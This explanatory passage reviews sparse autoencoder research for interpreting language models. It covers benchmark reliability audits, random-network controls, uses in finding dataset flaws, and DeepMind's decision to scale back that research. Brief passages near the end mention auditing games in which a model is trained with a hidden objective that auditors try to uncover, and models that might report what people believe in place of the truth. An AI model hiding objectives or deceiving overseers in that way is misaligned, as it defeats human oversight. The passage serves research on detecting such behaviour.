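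Dictionaries with lower reconstruction error didn't reliably score better on other measures. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK ones, but had the best results on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values. The older ReLU dictionaries reconstructed worst, yet the widest of them did best at detecting a concept with one latent when L0 was above 200. Wider dictionaries generally reconstructed better and had latents that were easier to explain, but for most kinds of dictionary, the wider ones also had more absorption and separated concepts less cleanly. An L0 between 50 and 150 was a reasonable compromise.

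Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the same progress in their classification tasks. They compared eight kinds of autoencoder published between October 2023 and December 2024 and saw a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant.

Some of these rankings may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six measures from *SAEBench* by rescoring the same dictionary with different random seeds, following scores during training, and testing several of the measures on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Two of the measures did badly. Both check whether switching off a few latents removes one concept without disturbing others:

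- Targeted probe perturbation had an average score of 0.094 when the test switched off 50 latents. Two dictionaries would have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole average, before a single run of each could reliably tell them apart.
- Spurious correlation removal, which is based on the profession classifier from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, was negatively correlated with true quality on the artificial data when the test switched off many latents.

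With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes a dictionary worse. Chanin recommends against using either measure. The most reliable measure he tested was a version of the classification test that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, but even that separated variants of the same design poorly. On several other measures, a different one of four similar Matryoshka dictionaries scored best with each of three training seeds.

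The audit weakens some of the evidence for Matryoshka dictionaries, since spurious correlation removal was one of the measures on which they did best. It doesn't affect the evidence that they have lower absorption, which Chanin did not audit. The audit also makes small improvements in any new design hard to trust without several training runs.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, and Matryoshka training was better at removing spurious correlations only in Gemma, the larger model. Chanin's tests on Gemma also used layer 12. Activations are different near the start and end of the network, so a design that does best at layer 12 could do worse there. Testing more layers could well change the ranking, which matters when choosing one design for a whole network.

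### Random models and random directions

Comparing a dictionary with a random control tests whether it achieves anything beyond chance. One kind of control is a dictionary trained on a model that has learned nothing, such as the model with shuffled weights that Bricken and colleagues used. Heap, Lawson and colleagues studied the same problem in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025).

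A random network still turns each token into a different vector, so an autoencoder can find latents for particular words. The text on which those latents fire will show a clear pattern, but the pattern comes from the text and not from anything the model has learned. A high interpretability score alone is therefore poor evidence that a latent matches a feature.

The second kind of control keeps the trained model and restricts the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. This autoencoder still performed strongly, and the researchers conclude that autoencoders may do well by combining almost random directions, without discovering the model's features.

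That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the constraint leaves more freedom than it appears to. If **r** is the random starting direction and **u** is any perpendicular direction of length 1, then

**w** = 0.8**r** + 0.6**u**

also has length 1 and meets the constraint. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature. This is too low to count as a match under the rules that Leask and colleagues or Paulo and Belrose used, but it is far from random. The constraint also applies to the decoder, while the encoder determines when a latent fires. What the control does establish is that good reconstruction can't tell us whether the learned directions are right.

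Developers of these methods can point out that untrained autoencoders score lower on interpretability than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that all their dictionaries detected known concepts significantly better than the same number of individual residual-stream coordinates. Smith and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic, see far more structure in dictionaries than chance would produce.

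The best way to test a latent's label is to change the latent and see what the model does. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that steering tests a label in a way that reading text can't, because a latent labelled "baseball" should make the model write about baseball. Ferrando and colleagues provided similar evidence when they used a latent for unknown entities to make a model refuse. But such tests support only the latents that researchers try, and a dictionary has far too many to test them all carefully.

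### Finding problems that nobody was looking for

A probe can only find what its labels describe. With a dictionary, researchers can compare which latents activate on two sets of text and discover a difference they hadn't expected. This is the main argument for using dictionaries for discovery and probes for detection.

In DeepMind's own experiment, a dictionary helped reveal a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers then realised that only the harmless collection contained questions, and they corrected this and other formatting differences. The correction also helped the linear probe, which would probably have learned the same accidental cues, so the comparison between the two somewhat understates what the dictionary contributed. Because the problem was in the data, researchers could also use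 an open model with a good set of dictionaries to check data meant for a different model.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in public datasets. One latent separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Another latent, from a dictionary with a million latents, fired on ungrammatical sentences and conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Three language models checked 1,000 of those labels, and their majority vote differed from 25% of them.

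In both cases the researchers later made the same discovery with logistic regression, by looking at the text that the probe responded to most strongly. On the mislabelled sentences, however, the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels. Latents could also be quicker to use, since websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions, and a list of latents can reveal several differences where a probe gives one combined score.

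Auditing games test discovery more directly. Researchers give a model a hidden objective, and auditors try to find out what it is. Marks and others at Anthropic ran such a game, and dictionaries at first seemed unusually useful in it. But Marks says that semantic search, which looks for text by meaning, also worked well. He concludes that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised. Searching this way requires access to the training data, which people outside a company usually don't have.

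*Sparse Feature Circuits* removed the gender cue from a profession classifier by switching off latents. Marks says the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text also works well. He is now less confident that switching off latents would succeed on harder problems, but still thinks it addresses a need that few other techniques can.

Dictionaries are needed when nobody can produce the labelled examples to train a probe. Suppose a model's answers might be either its best estimate of the truth or its prediction of what people will believe. The two match on every question that people can check and answer correctly, so those questions can't train a probe to tell them apart. Researchers might be able to separate them without labels if they could recognise latents for each. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, and only about 35% in finding entirely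 unexpected problems. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put as much effort into creating data as they do into interpretability.

The large detection and steering comparisons can't settle that dispute, because they all started with known concepts. They also provide little evidence about the value of dictionaries at every layer. Covering every layer can help more with discovery than with detection, because a researcher looking for an unknown problem has no labels for choosing the best layer in advance. However, it also gives the researcher many more latents to read.

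### Why DeepMind cut back its research and still released more dictionaries

After the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They had other reasons as well. Other groups had reported poor results on classification, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models. Dictionaries also had known faults, such as absorption and missing features. The few cases where they beat good alternatives mostly involved narrow tasks, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text), a concept that is easy for a dictionary to capture. The team argued that if dictionaries were a major advance, convincing uses should not be so hard to find.

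The team still expected dictionaries to help with exploring puzzling behaviour. But it no longer hoped that a little more work would make models easy to understand, and it thought the field had put too much effort into dictionaries because of that hope. It wanted future work to focus on known faults instead of small gains in reconstruction, and it named Matryoshka training as an encouraging example. For the time being, it planned to study other subjects, including models trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

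DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. The release is consistent with the earlier decision, because supplying a tool is different from doing basic research to improve it. The new suite also used Smith and colleagues' advice on chat data and their method for suppressing latents that fire too often.

Training a dictionary just to detect one known concept makes little sense when a probe with a few thousand weights does it better. But if a suite of trained dictionaries is freely available, a researcher puzzled by a model's behaviour can search them for possible explanations and then test the promising ones with simpler tools.
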